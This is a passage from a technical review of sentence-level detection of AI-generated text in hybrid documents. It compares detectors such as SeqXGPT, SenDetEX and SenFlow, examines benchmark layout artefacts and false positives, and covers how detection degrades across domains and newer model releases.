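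Xu, Ren and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the same kinds of question with three prompts: a plain request, a request to answer as a Reddit user, and "Explain like I am five". A classifier trained on the plain answers had an F1 of 0.64 on the answers for five-year-olds. A classifier trained on the answers for five-year-olds had an F1 of 0.89 on the plain ones, probably because the simpler answers were closer to human writing and gave it fewer easy differences to learn. Since only the prompt changed, some of what the first classifier had learned was an effect of the prompt.

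There is also good evidence that models have individual habits. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on their grammatical features to choose among seven sources, the human authors and six models. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing, and it mostly confused the larger and smaller versions of the same model. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) also found that reviews by six models formed separate clusters. Druck reports that GPT-6 Astra describes things by what they aren't 12 times as often as people do, that Claude writes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often, and that Gemini uses intensifiers 13 times as often. But Graphite used only one prompt for all the models, so some of these ratios may shrink with other prompts.

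Such habits can change with each release. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes an update to the Graphite study, in which Opus 5.5's vocabulary was 19% closer to that of human articles than its predecessor's was. But 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns still appeared at least twice as often in Opus 5.5's articles as in human ones.

The features that several chat models share seem to come from instruction tuning, the further training that developers give chat models. Reinhart and colleagues compared Llama 3 before and after this training. The untuned versions used most grammatical features at nearly human rates. One type of classifier could tell their text from human text only about 75% of the time, but did much better on the tuned versions. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that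 the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram also often classify text from untuned models as human. These detectors therefore largely recognise the style of chat assistants, which not every language model shares.

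## Judging a sentence alone or with its neighbours

Neighbouring sentences can supply evidence that a single sentence lacks. If a chat model puts a participial clause in a quarter of its sentences, and does so independently from one sentence to the next, a run of four has a 68% chance of containing at least one such clause. In a hybrid document, though, some neighbours may have a different author, and the detector has no advance information about which ones.

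### Three ways to label four sentences

Suppose a student writes the first sentence of a four-sentence paragraph about bees and pastes the other three from a chat model. The table shows invented results for three kinds of detector.

| Sentence | Author | Score when judged alone | Words labelled machine-written | Joint label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "My gran kept bees behind the garage." | student | 0.10 | 0 of 7 | human |
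| 2. "Bees play a vital role in pollination." | model | 0.90 | 6 of 7 | machine |
| 3. "Many plants depend on them." | model | 0.30 | 3 of 5 | machine |
| 4. "Protecting these pollinators is therefore essential for biodiversity." | model | 0.80 | 7 of 8 | machine |

**Sentence classification** scores each sentence alone. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags sentences 2 and 4 and misses sentence 3, which almost anyone could have written.

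**Sequence labelling** feeds the whole paragraph to a network that labels every word, and each sentence then takes the most common label among its words. The surrounding words can influence the labels inside a sentence, so sentence 3 is narrowly flagged, with three of its five words labelled machine-written.

**Joint prediction** chooses all four labels together and charges a cost for each switch of author. The usual tool is a conditional random field, or CRF, which gives a labelling $y$ of $N$ sentences the score

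$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(y_i) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} T(y_{i-1}, y_i), \qquad P(y) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y')}}$$

Here $e_i(y_i)$ measures how well a label fits sentence $i$, $T$ raises or lowers the score for each pair of neighbouring labels, and the sum over $y'$ covers every possible labelling. Training raises the probability $P$ of the correct labelling.

In the example, let $e_i$ be the logarithm of the probability from the third column, and let each switch between labels divide the result by 2.5. Classifying each sentence alone gives the labels human, machine, human, machine, whose probabilities multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.454. The three switches reduce this to 0.029. Labelling the last three sentences machine-written gives a lower product, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.194, but its single switch reduces it only to 0.078, the highest score of any labelling. The Viterbi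 algorithm finds the highest-scoring labelling without trying them all. It moves through the text from left to right and, at each sentence, keeps only the best way of reaching each label.

If the student had written sentence 3 herself, the calculation would be the same and the label would be wrong.

### SeqXGPT and word-by-word labels

Wang and colleagues published the first benchmark for this task, SeqXGPT-Bench, and a sequence-labelling detector, SeqXGPT. They took 6,000 human documents, including news, reviews, web pages and scientific articles, and kept the first one to three sentences of each. Five generators (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, LLaMA and GPT-3.5-turbo) continued these openings, which gave 30,000 hybrid documents, a tenth of them for testing. Wang and colleagues don't mention keeping the five continuations of each opening in the same split, so some human sentences in the test set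 may also appear in the training set.

SeqXGPT classifies text using only the log probabilities that four open models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and LLaMA, assign to each token. The models split words into tokens differently, so SeqXGPT converts the token values into word values, which gives four numbers per word. Wang and colleagues compare these sequences to sound waves and process them with a method from speech recognition. Five convolution layers combine each word's numbers with those of nearby words, within a window of 13 words. Two attention layers then connect the output for each word with the rest of the document, and a final layer assigns the label.

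The comparison with RoBERTa includes a version that classifies single sentences and one that labels words in the whole document. The table gives macro-F1.

| Task | RoBERTa, single sentences | RoBERTa, whole document | SeqXGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or one known generator | 0.80 to 0.84 | not tested | 0.93 to 0.98 |
| Human or any of the five generators | 0.951 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| Human or which of the five | 0.529 | 0.649 | 0.957 |
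| Human or which of the five, on new documents | 0.352 | 0.606 | 0.928 |

The second row matters most to a teacher who only wants to know whether a machine wrote a sentence. The three detectors are practically equal there, and context made RoBERTa slightly worse. SeqXGPT's large lead is in naming the generator, where it has an advantage because four of the five generators are also the models that supply its probabilities.

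SeqXGPT's attention and convolution layers are both necessary for identifying which model generated a sentence. Without the attention layers, macro-F1 fell from 0.957 to 0.569, and SeqXGPT recognised almost none of GPT-3.5-turbo's sentences. Without the convolution layers, it labelled everything as human.

Every human sentence in the data comes from the opening of a document, a limitation that affects these results. A detector that reads the whole document can learn that the first sentences are human and the rest are not. *Machine-Generated Text Localization* (2024) criticises this layout and builds articles with several machine-written sections.

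Wang and colleagues' test on whole documents suggests that this happened to RoBERTa. The single-sentence version recognised 92% of 200 fully human documents, but the version that read whole documents recognised only 36.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to a shortage of human training sentences from later in a document. SeqXGPT still recognised 93.5%, perhaps because the word probabilities it uses reveal less about position than the words do.

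The other limit is that the test against one known generator left out GPT-3.5-turbo, the only chat model in the benchmark. Two of the competing methods need the generator's probabilities, which OpenAI didn't provide, but RoBERTa and SeqXGPT could have run without them. SeqXGPT's lead of 13 to 15 points therefore comes entirely from models without chat training. When the task was to name the generator, whole-document RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.944 on GPT-3.5-turbo's sentences and SeqXGPT had 0.939.

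### SenDetEX and the regenerated sentence

SeqXGPT relies on how probable each word is. Jiang, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *SenDetEX*, add a comparison with what a language model would have written in the same place. SenDetEX processes a sentence in four steps:

1. A proxy model, which stands in for the unknown generator, reads the three preceding sentences and writes its own next sentence. The proxy is Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on 2,000 outputs from each. If no sentence comes before, the proxy rephrases the sentence itself.
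2. The proxy reads the real sentence and records two numbers for each token: the token's probability, and the entropy of the proxy's prediction. Entropy measures how open the choice was. It is 0.69 when two words have a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.06 when one word has 0.99.
3. A small network condenses the two series into a "style" vector. One branch covers five neighbouring tokens at a time and the other connects distant ones. The proxy also converts the real and the regenerated sentence into vectors that represent their meaning.
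4. Attention layers combine the three vectors, and a classifier turns the result into a probability.

The regenerated sentence is useful because a machine-written sentence tends to resemble what another language model would write at that point. After "Bees play a vital role in pollination.", the proxy might well produce something close to "Many plants depend on them." and would be less likely to produce a remark about the student's grandmother.

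To test SenDetEX, Jiang and colleagues randomly masked about a third of the sentences in news reports and stories and had GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 fill the gaps. Their perplexity filter favours detectors like SenDetEX. It kept a document whose perplexity dropped from 26.83 to 22.21 and rejected one whose perplexity rose from 23.64 to 24.88.

SenDetEX reached an F1 of 0.97 to 0.98 on familiar data, 0.95 to 0.96 on an unfamiliar generator, and about 0.95 on an unfamiliar kind of text. The best competitor scored 0.92 to 0.93, about 0.90 and about 0.88 on the same three tests. These figures don't fit well with the Matthews correlation coefficients in the same tables, which are 1 for perfect labels and 0 for chance. With a third of the sentences machine-written, an F1 of 0.97 implies a coefficient above 0.9, but Jiang and colleagues report about 0.80. One of the two measures must be wrong or calculated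 in an unusual way.

The experiments on context are informative if the errors affect all versions equally. F1 rose as the proxy received more preceding sentences, up to three, then levelled off. Removing the regenerated sentence lowered F1 from 0.974 to 0.956 on familiar news reports, and from 0.950 to 0.916 when the detector had trained on news and was tested on stories. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks when a sentence has little or no context.

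SenDetEX still labels each sentence separately. Its label for sentence 3 depends on the wording of sentence 2 but not on whether it flagged sentence 2 as machine-written.

### MOSAIC and SenFlow

In June 2026, Luo and colleagues published the benchmark MOSAIC and the detector SenFlow, which predicts the labels of all sentences in a document jointly. MOSAIC has 16,000 hybrid documents (280,995 sentences), half from PubMed abstracts and half from the news collection XSum. They replaced about 30% of the sentences in each document, in one, two or three blocks separated by human text. DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2 received the document with numbered gaps and wrote one sentence for each gap.

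Luo and colleagues then required each new sentence to have at least four words and to be between a quarter and two and a half times as long as the document's average human sentence. They also applied their loose 15-point perplexity filter. They stress that the overall perplexity gap between originals and hybrids is below 0.4, but perplexity drops by 1.3 points in the news reports with Kimi's sentences.

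SenFlow also begins with a proxy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on samples from the generators. It processes the whole document once and outputs a meaning vector, token probabilities and entropies for each sentence. Small networks then merge these into one vector per sentence.

SenFlow then treats the document as a graph in which each sentence is a node. Connections between nodes let information pass from one sentence's vector to another's. They come from two tables of weights:

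$$A = g\,A^{\text{pos}} + (1-g)\,A^{\text{sem}}$$

$A^{\text{pos}}$ gives adjacent sentences a weight of 1 and sentences two places apart a weight of 0.5. $A^{\text{sem}}$ connects each sentence to the three most similar sentences anywhere in the document. SenFlow learns the mixing weight $g$, which settled at 0.83, so position counts for much more than similarity. SenFlow also scales the weights so that each sentence's connections sum to 1. If a sentence's link to itself also has a weight of 1, sentence 3 in the bee paragraph takes 2/7 of its positional input from itself, 2/7 each from sentences 2 and 4, and 1/7 from sentence 1.

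Each of three layers updates the sentence vectors $Z$ according to

$$Z_{\text{new}} = Z + \phi(A Z W)$$

where $W$ holds learned weights and $\phi$ rescales the result and applies a nonlinear function. After three layers, information can travel up to six sentences along the positional links alone. A CRF then chooses the labels. It learned to favour keeping the same author over switching by a factor of about 2.5, the value in the bee example.

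Before SenFlow, *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (2025) and *Mixture of Detectors* (2025) placed a CRF on top of pretrained encoders to label tokens in mixed text. About 40,000 of the 50,000 documents in *Mixture of Detectors* switch author only once, so a penalty on switching suits them well.

The table shows macro-F1 on MOSAIC, averaged over its subsets. Luo and colleagues retrained every trained detector for each test and gave them all the same proxy.

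| Detector | All data pooled | Unseen generator | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (zero-shot) | 0.581 | | |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 0.667 | | |
| POGER | 0.776 | 0.722 | 0.747 |
| SeqXGPT | 0.806 | 0.736 | 0.762 |
| SenDetEX | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.769 |
| SenFlow | 0.940 | 0.868 | 0.811 |

POGER is a trained detector that uses the least predictable tokens of a sentence. SenFlow scores highest in every column, beating SenDetEX by 1.7 points on pooled data and by 4.2 on an unseen domain. Three runs from different random starting points gave almost identical pooled scores, but the other two columns come from single runs. The "unseen" generator may not have been completely new, because the proxy was fine-tuned on samples from the target generators and Luo and colleagues don't describe a separate proxy for this test.

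The drop from 0.940 to 0.811 is much larger than the difference between SenFlow and SenDetEX, so a user with a new kind of text loses more from the change than they regain by using the best method for including context.

To find out what each part contributes, Luo and colleagues removed one at a time from the full system.

| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Full SenFlow | 0.940 |
| Without the sentence graph | 0.922 |
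| Without the CRF | 0.931 |
| Without the network for token probabilities | 0.932 |
| Without the loss that groups sentences by author | 0.935 |

Without the graph, SenFlow is about as good as SenDetEX. All of these versions still use context, because the proxy reads the whole document. The experiment therefore measures the value of the graph and the CRF but not the full value of the neighbouring sentences.

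#### Sentence length after filtering

The machine-written sentences in MOSAIC are much shorter than the human-written ones around them, despite the filters. The table compares this gap with the scores of two detectors.

| Text and generator | Average words, human | Average words, machine | Macro-F1, SeqXGPT | Macro-F1, SenFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.1 | 13.0 | 0.863 | 0.956 |
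| PubMed, Kimi K2 | 27.6 | 18.2 | 0.762 | 0.942 |
| News, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 | 12.5 | 0.841 | 0.948 |
| News, Kimi K2 | 23.6 | 16.0 | 0.758 | 0.915 |

Luo and colleagues caution that the match between length and detectability is only a correlation. They report no length-only baseline, but a rough calculation suggests that one would do well. If sentence lengths were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 words, length alone would separate DeepSeek's sentences from human ones in the abstracts with an AUROC of 0.89, and Kimi's from human ones in the news reports with an AUROC of 0.75.

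The machine sentences may be shorter because the prompt asked the model to fill a numbered gap with one sentence, and a short linking remark is enough to do that. Chat models don't always write shorter sentences than people do, as the school essays of Zeng and colleagues showed. If the prompt caused the difference, length is a shortcut, and SenFlow's scores would drop on text a student pasted from an ordinary chat.

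### Finding the point where authorship changes

A detector can look for the places where the author changes, instead of labelling sentences. Zeng and colleagues define a boundary as a position $i$ where sentences $i$ and $i+1$ have different authors. The bee paragraph has one boundary, after sentence 1. An essay with pasted sentences at positions 7, 8 and 15 has four, after sentences 6, 8, 14 and 15.

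Dycke and colleagues define the task for documents in which the author can also change inside a sentence. They fix the number of switches in advance and define the correct labelling as the one with exactly that many switches that differs from the writing log on the fewest tokens. If someone assumes one switch in a text that has 23, even the correct labelling will misdescribe much of the text.

Zeng and colleagues first train the encoder of their detector, TriBERT, on triplets of a sentence, another of the same class, and one of the opposite class. Training moves the vectors of the first two closer together than those of the first and third. Then, at each gap between sentences, TriBERT averages the vectors of the $p$ sentences before it and the $p$ sentences after it, and measures the distance between the two averages. It proposes the three gaps with the largest distances as boundaries.

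The score is an F1 based on these three proposals,

$$F1@3 = \frac{2 \times \text{boundaries found}}{3 + \text{true boundaries}}$$

so an essay with only one boundary can score at most 2/4, or 0.5, even when TriBERT finds it. The table covers essays on familiar topics.

| Method | One boundary | Two boundaries | Three boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labelling each sentence | 0.398 | 0.601 | 0.730 |
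| TriBERT, $p=1$ | 0.430 | 0.646 | 0.752 |
| TriBERT, $p=2$ | 0.455 | 0.692 | 0.622 |
| TriBERT, $p=4$ | 0.486 | 0.641 | 0.514 |
| TriBERT, $p=6$ | 0.477 | 0.526 | 0.466 |
| Highest possible with three proposals | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With $p=4$, TriBERT's score of 0.486 means one of its three proposals was the true boundary in about 97% of single-boundary essays. Three random guesses would include it about a quarter of the time. On unfamiliar essay topics, TriBERT's rate was 87%.

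Averaging neighbouring sentences helps only when long stretches of the text have the same author. It reduces the noise in single sentences, but with more boundaries between authors, the averages increasingly mix the two authors' sentences and weaken the contrast between them. The best number of sentences to average therefore falls from four to two to one as the number of boundaries rises.

Newer work borrows from change-point detection, a branch of statistics that looks for sudden shifts in a series. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) applies it to hybrid documents. A classical version compares the average score before and after each possible split of $n$ sentences:

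$$C_k = \sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}}\;\left|\bar{x}_{1..k} - \bar{x}_{k+1..n}\right|$$

Suppose a detector gives eight sentences the scores 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. A split after the fourth gives $C_4 = 1.41 \times 0.55 = 0.78$. A split after the seventh gives 0.45, partly because the square-root factor is smaller when one side has only one sentence. This makes the method less sensitive to isolated high scores, but it can also cause it to miss a single pasted sentence.

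According to *LA-CPD* (2026), it is still hard to tell real changes of author from ordinary fluctuations in the scores, and to choose the boundaries when their number is unknown. Hybrid essays usually involve both problems.

### Authorship or the layout of the benchmark

Looking at neighbouring sentences could improve detection for two reasons. Sentences by the same author may share a style, so evidence from one helps classify another. Benchmark builders may also place machine-written sentences next to each other, so a detector scores higher by giving neighbouring sentences the same label.

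In MOSAIC, machine-written sentences tend to sit together, so one sentence's label is strong evidence about the next. An average document has 17.6 sentences, about five of them machine-written, and 3.4 switches of author, where random placement would produce about seven. The sentence after a machine-written one is also machine-written about two-thirds of the time, compared with 30% of all sentences. Given that a sentence is machine-written, a detector could therefore multiply the odds that the next one is too by more than four, without examining its wording.

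Luo and colleagues anticipate this objection and give two main replies. One is that SenFlow's lead is largest on an unseen domain, where a detector that had overfitted to the block layout should do worse. But the same program built the blocks in both domains, so the layout is one of the few things that don't change between the medical abstracts and the news. A detector that exploited it should therefore keep its advantage.

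The other reply is that SenFlow beats SenDetEX by 1.6, 2.4 and 1.8 points on documents with one, two and three machine-written blocks, so its advantage does not depend on the number of blocks. But copying a neighbouring sentence's verdict should work best on single-block documents, which have the longest uninterrupted machine-written runs. Luo and colleagues add that prior benchmarks also used a single block, although Jiang and colleagues describe random masking and irregular alternation in theirs.

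The errors by position offer somewhat better support for Luo and colleagues. SenFlow's largest improvement over SenDetEX, 5.7 points, is on machine-written sentences that directly follow a human one, where copying the previous sentence's label would hurt. However, the next sentence usually belongs to the same machine-written block, and SenFlow's graph uses it too. Luo and colleagues also define a category for human sentences directly after a machine-written one, where copying would produce false accusations, but they give no error rate for it.

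Jiang and colleagues' data is the clearest evidence that context carries information about authorship. They masked sentences at random, so masked sentences form blocks only by chance, and the regenerated sentence still improved the results. SenDetEX also can't copy its verdict from other sentences, because it never uses their labels. But some of the gain may come from their perplexity filter.

Park and Kim (2026), in *Relational Over-Regularization*, provide indirect evidence from whole documents. They measured how similar each sentence is to the next and found that this similarity varied more within machine-written texts than within human ones on all four benchmarks. The difference is modest. A random machine-written text varied more than a random human one between 61% and 69% of the time. Some newer generators instead produce unusually even transitions, and Park and Kim's detector does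 worse on them. Each text in the study has one author, so the results don't show whether three pasted sentences would show the same pattern.

Adding neighbouring sentences doesn't always help more than using a stronger model. In the contest described by Mollá and colleagues, BERT given the sentences immediately before and after the target scored lower than a larger model given one sentence at a time.

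Real co-writing is less orderly than any of these benchmarks. In the logged sessions of Dycke and colleagues, the author changed about once every 19 words, compared with about once every 117 words in MOSAIC's documents. *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* (2024) criticises synthetic hybrids as too simple and uneven only in limited ways. Jiang and colleagues point out that frequent changes of author make it hard to find stretches by a single writer.

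An experiment could separate the two explanations. Builders could fill the same gaps in two versions of a benchmark, one with blocks and one with scattered sentences, then train and test a detector on every combination of the two. If context stopped helping on scattered sentences, the gain came from the block layout. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues ran this test. Without it, the most likely explanation is that context gives some real evidence and that block benchmarks exaggerate its value.

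### What a flag means when it depends on the neighbours

A joint detector's result for a sentence depends partly on the text around it. In the bee example, "Many plants depend on them." scored 0.30 on its own. Adding up the probabilities of all labellings in which it is machine-written gives 0.56, because the sentences on both sides look machine-written. If those two sentences had each scored 0.10, the same calculation would give 0.09.

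If a detector takes neighbouring sentences into account, a student who pastes in one machine-written sentence can make her own sentences around it look suspicious. Luo and colleagues give an example from a news report about a man charged with supporting a terrorist organisation. Kimi wrote sentences 2, 3 and 10, and a journalist wrote the rest. SenFlow flagged sentences 3 to 6 and sentence 10, so it caught two of the three machine-written sentences but also flagged three of the journalist's. SenDetEX also flagged sentences 5 and 6, so their wording may have looked machine-written by itself, but only SenFlow flagged sentence 4. Luo and colleagues attribute SenFlow's false flags to its CRF, which tends to give neighbouring sentences the same label.

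If a joint detector flags four sentences in a row, one or two strongly machine-like sentences may have produced all four flags, so a reader who counts them as four independent findings will be overconfident. It is safer to treat the run as a single finding with uncertain boundaries. If the detector also provides sentence-only scores, the reader can use them to see which sentences support that finding.

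The false positive rate also has to be measured on the same kind of document as the one being checked. If a student wrote an essay alone, none of its sentences have machine-written neighbours, which should make them less likely to be wrongly flagged. MOSAIC can't be used to confirm this because every document in it is a hybrid with about 30% machine-written sentences. Luo and colleagues list shares of 5% to 10% as untested. SenFlow's macro-F1 of 0.940 therefore doesn't measure how often it would flag a sentence in an essay written entirely by a student.

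## New subjects, newer models and edited sentences

SenFlow lost far more performance when the kind of text changed than it gained from its sentence graph, and most other detectors have the same weakness. Distribution shift is a difference between a detector's training data and the text it is used on. Correcting the scores for a new prevalence of machine-written sentences doesn't help, because that correction assumes the sentences within each class stay the same. Suppose a classifier trained on school essays has learned that a chat model writes sentences like "The samples reached room temperature within an hour" five times as often as pupils do. With equal classes, it scores such a sentence at 5/6, or 0.83. Chemists write these sentences about as often as chat models do, so in a lab report the right score is about 0.5, and the classifier will wrongly flag sentences that chemists wrote themselves.

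A new subject or genre changes the sentences of both classes, so it can raise the false positive rate and lower recall. A new generator changes only the machine-written class, so the false positive rate stays the same but the detector misses more machine-written sentences. Editing makes the classes themselves less distinct, because a human sentence that a model has polished, or a machine sentence that a person has corrected, has traces of both. Detectors also generally do worse on machine text that someone has deliberately disguised than on unaltered output.

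### New subjects and genres

MAGE, a 2024 benchmark, left whole kinds of writing and groups of generators out of its training data, and detectors did noticeably worse on them. RAID, from the same year, has text from 11 generators, and older detectors score poorly on it. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports an average AUROC on RAID of 0.83 for the trained detector RADAR and 0.60 for a RoBERTa detector, which does worse than chance on text from one of the generators.

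Both benchmarks label whole documents, while *HACo-Det* runs a similar test on sentences and words. It starts from 11,200 human texts averaging about 3,900 words, divided equally among news, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. One of four chat models (Llama 3, Mixtral, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini) paraphrased several passages of 10 to 15 sentences in each text. Every sentence in a paraphrased passage counts as machine-written, but a word does only if it didn't occur in the original passage.

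If a model turns "The team repeated the trial twice" into "The researchers repeated the trial two times", the sentence counts as machine-written, but only the words "researchers", "two" and "times" do. In the test set, about 30% of the sentences and 12% of the words are machine-written, so roughly 60% of the words in a paraphrased sentence still count as human. *HACo-Det* classifies each sentence by a majority vote over its words, so a perfect word detector would classify many paraphrased sentences as human. The best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, nevertheless detected 95% of the paraphrased sentences, which suggests that it was trained on sentence labels for this task.

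The table shows how DeBERTa did on familiar kinds of text, and on each kind after training on the other three.

| Test text | F1, words | F1, sentences | Human sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds, familiar | 0.831 | 0.966 | 2.2% |
| News, new | 0.826 | 0.964 | 3.4% |
| Wikipedia, new | 0.800 | 0.935 | 4.8% |
| Scientific papers, new | 0.776 | 0.920 | 8.3% |
| Stories, new | 0.830 | 0.904 | 10.0% |

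The F1 on sentences drops by only 0.06 in the worst case, but the false positive rate rises from 2.2% to 10%. Someone who wrote a 20-sentence story without AI could expect two sentences to be wrongly flagged. Part of the gap may be because stories are harder to classify than the average text, but this can't be checked without a separate score for familiar stories.

*HACo-Det* says in one place that fine-tuned detectors generalise worst and in another that DeBERTa holds up well. Both descriptions fit the numbers. Fine-tuned detectors' scores fall the most because zero-shot detectors start close to chance and have little room to fall. SeqXGPT dropped from 0.674 on familiar text to between 0.458 and 0.573 on new kinds, while DeBERTa stayed above 0.9.

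The shift in this experiment is also fairly mild, because the same four models paraphrased every kind of text in the same way. *HACo-Det* also trained DeBERTa on the paper's paraphrases and tested it on SeqXGPT-Bench, where models continue a human opening, and then did the reverse. Both times, performance fell more than after any change of subject or generator. A detector trained on paraphrased sentences may therefore do badly on sentences that a model wrote from scratch, even if the subject and the model are the same.

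### Why a detector for ChatGPT ages

Guo and colleagues trained their detectors on answers that ChatGPT gave in its first weeks. OpenAI has since replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times, so a "ChatGPT detector" from 2023 was built to detect a model that ChatGPT no longer uses. Even a precise model name can cover several versions. *WaveDetect* reports results for older detectors on successive versions of the same models. The RoBERTa detector's AUROC varied by up to 0.15 between versions of GPT-4o and by up to 0.55 between versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. RADAR's AUROC varied by only 0.03 on both.

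In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured this ageing over three years of model releases. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each of 4,000 PNAS abstracts from 2009 to 2018. Each model first reduced the abstract to key points and then wrote a new abstract from them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on different selections of these rewrites and set every threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

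A detector trained and tested on the same model version typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno then trained detectors only on a company's earlier versions, which is the usual situation when a new model comes out. These detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 versions with predecessors. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 Meta model, at 3.8%. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward.

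So detectors lose accuracy in sudden drops rather than gradually. Updating a detector for new models can also make it miss older text that is still in circulation. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

Nakajima and Mizuno looked for a warning sign in the vocabulary. They counted how often each version used each word and compared the resulting distributions $P$ and $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

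$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with base-2 logarithms. The result is 0 if each word is equally common in both versions and 1 if the versions share no words. For example, if the only words are "highlight" and "underscore", and one version uses "highlight" 75% of the time and the other 25%, then $M$ gives each word a probability of 0.5 and the result is 0.19.

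Detection carried over less well between versions that diverged more, with a rank correlation of −0.85 over all 253 pairs of versions. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer diverged most from their predecessors. A detector's owner could therefore have a new model rewrite a few thousand texts, compare the word counts, and decide whether to test the detector again. But this evidence is only a correlation, and the abstracts all come from one journal.

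Collecting text from every new version doesn't fully solve the problem either. The table compares four ways to screen abstracts for all 23 versions.

| Detector | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, one per version, any of which can flag | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| The same 23 with a joint threshold | about 1% | about one in six |
| One detector trained on all versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
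| Pangram 3.3.2, a commercial detector | 0.02% | 79.8% |

If the 23 detectors made independent mistakes, they would together flag $1 - 0.99^{23}$, or 21%, of human abstracts. Because their mistakes overlap, they flag 12%. The single detector trained on only about 140 rewrites from each version. When it trained on all the available rewrites, it still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's.

Pangram's miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer and was not significantly related to the models' release dates. Pangram did much better in the test by Desai and colleagues, which used a newer version of the product, much longer texts and different generators. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026.

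The detectors in *LLMTrace* (2025) did slightly better on newer generators than on older ones, which is another reason not to treat age itself as the cause. This is probably because their training data contained plenty of text from recent commercial models and little from small, old ones. Accuracy depends on whether the training data includes text from a similar generator, and for a newly released model it often doesn't.

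#### The same problem with single sentences

All of the abstracts were whole texts. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained classifiers based on DistilBERT, a small encoder, on single sentences from arXiv abstracts and from rewrites by several models. The classifiers almost always caught more than 89% of the machine-written sentences from the generator they were trained on. But one trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

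They also ran Pangram on whole abstracts in March 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. It labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully or partly machine-written, though it was nearly perfect on older models. Its detection rate rose substantially after an update in May. Pangram reported 99.5% for GPT-5.4 at about the same time, and the difference may come from the length of the texts or the prompt. A user who checked texts in the weeks between a model's release and the detector's update could have got much worse results than the published figures.

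Human writing changes too, which is harder to fix. Builders can always generate more machine text, but the text they can trust to be human dates from before late 2022. To estimate the effect, Ren and colleagues pretended that chat models had appeared in 2010. They trained a sentence classifier on human abstracts from that year and tested it on later ones. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. Another method, which estimates the share of machine-written sentences in a whole collection, gave 15% for the 2020 abstracts, when the true share was practically zero. Both results concern scientific abstracts, where subjects and jargon change quickly, and other genres may change more slowly.

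Ren and colleagues propose adapting the detector to the texts that people submit to it. They use positive-unlabelled learning, the method that Tian and colleagues applied to short texts. In its ideal form, it chooses the classifier $f$ that solves

$$\min_f\; P_U\big(f(x)=\text{human}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_H\big(f(x)=\text{human}\big) = 1$$

where $H$ is a collection of known human sentences and $U$ is the unlabelled batch to be judged. The classifier has to accept every known human sentence and flag as much of the batch as it can. If a class hands in 600 sentences, and 570 of them resemble the known human ones, the other 30 stand out even if nobody has ever trained a detector on their generator. On new generators, the detection rate came close to that of a classifier trained on labelled text from the same generator, and sometimes exceeded it.

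A teacher with a single essay can't use this method, because it needs a batch with enough similar machine-written sentences. It will also flag sentences the students wrote themselves if they write differently from the people in $H$. To handle changes in human writing, Ren and colleagues swap the roles and start from known machine-written sentences. This version wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences from 2020, compared with 27% for the ordinary classifier, but it was worse at catching machine-written ones. Each version works only if the class it starts from has stayed the same.

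#### Which generators researchers have tested

The newest generators in tests of sentence labels are GPT-5.4, in the benchmark by Bsharat and colleagues, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, in the benchmark by Luo and colleagues. Yang and colleagues included models as new as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they tested the related task of locating where a text switches between human and machine writing.

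No published test of sentence labels appears to cover GPT-5.6, Muse-Glimmer, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Nakajima and Mizuno included GPT-5.6 and Muse-Glimmer but judged whole abstracts, and they left out Claude models. Recall can fall from nearly complete to almost zero with a single model release, so good results on GPT-5.4 are weak evidence about these models.

### Documents edited in nine steps

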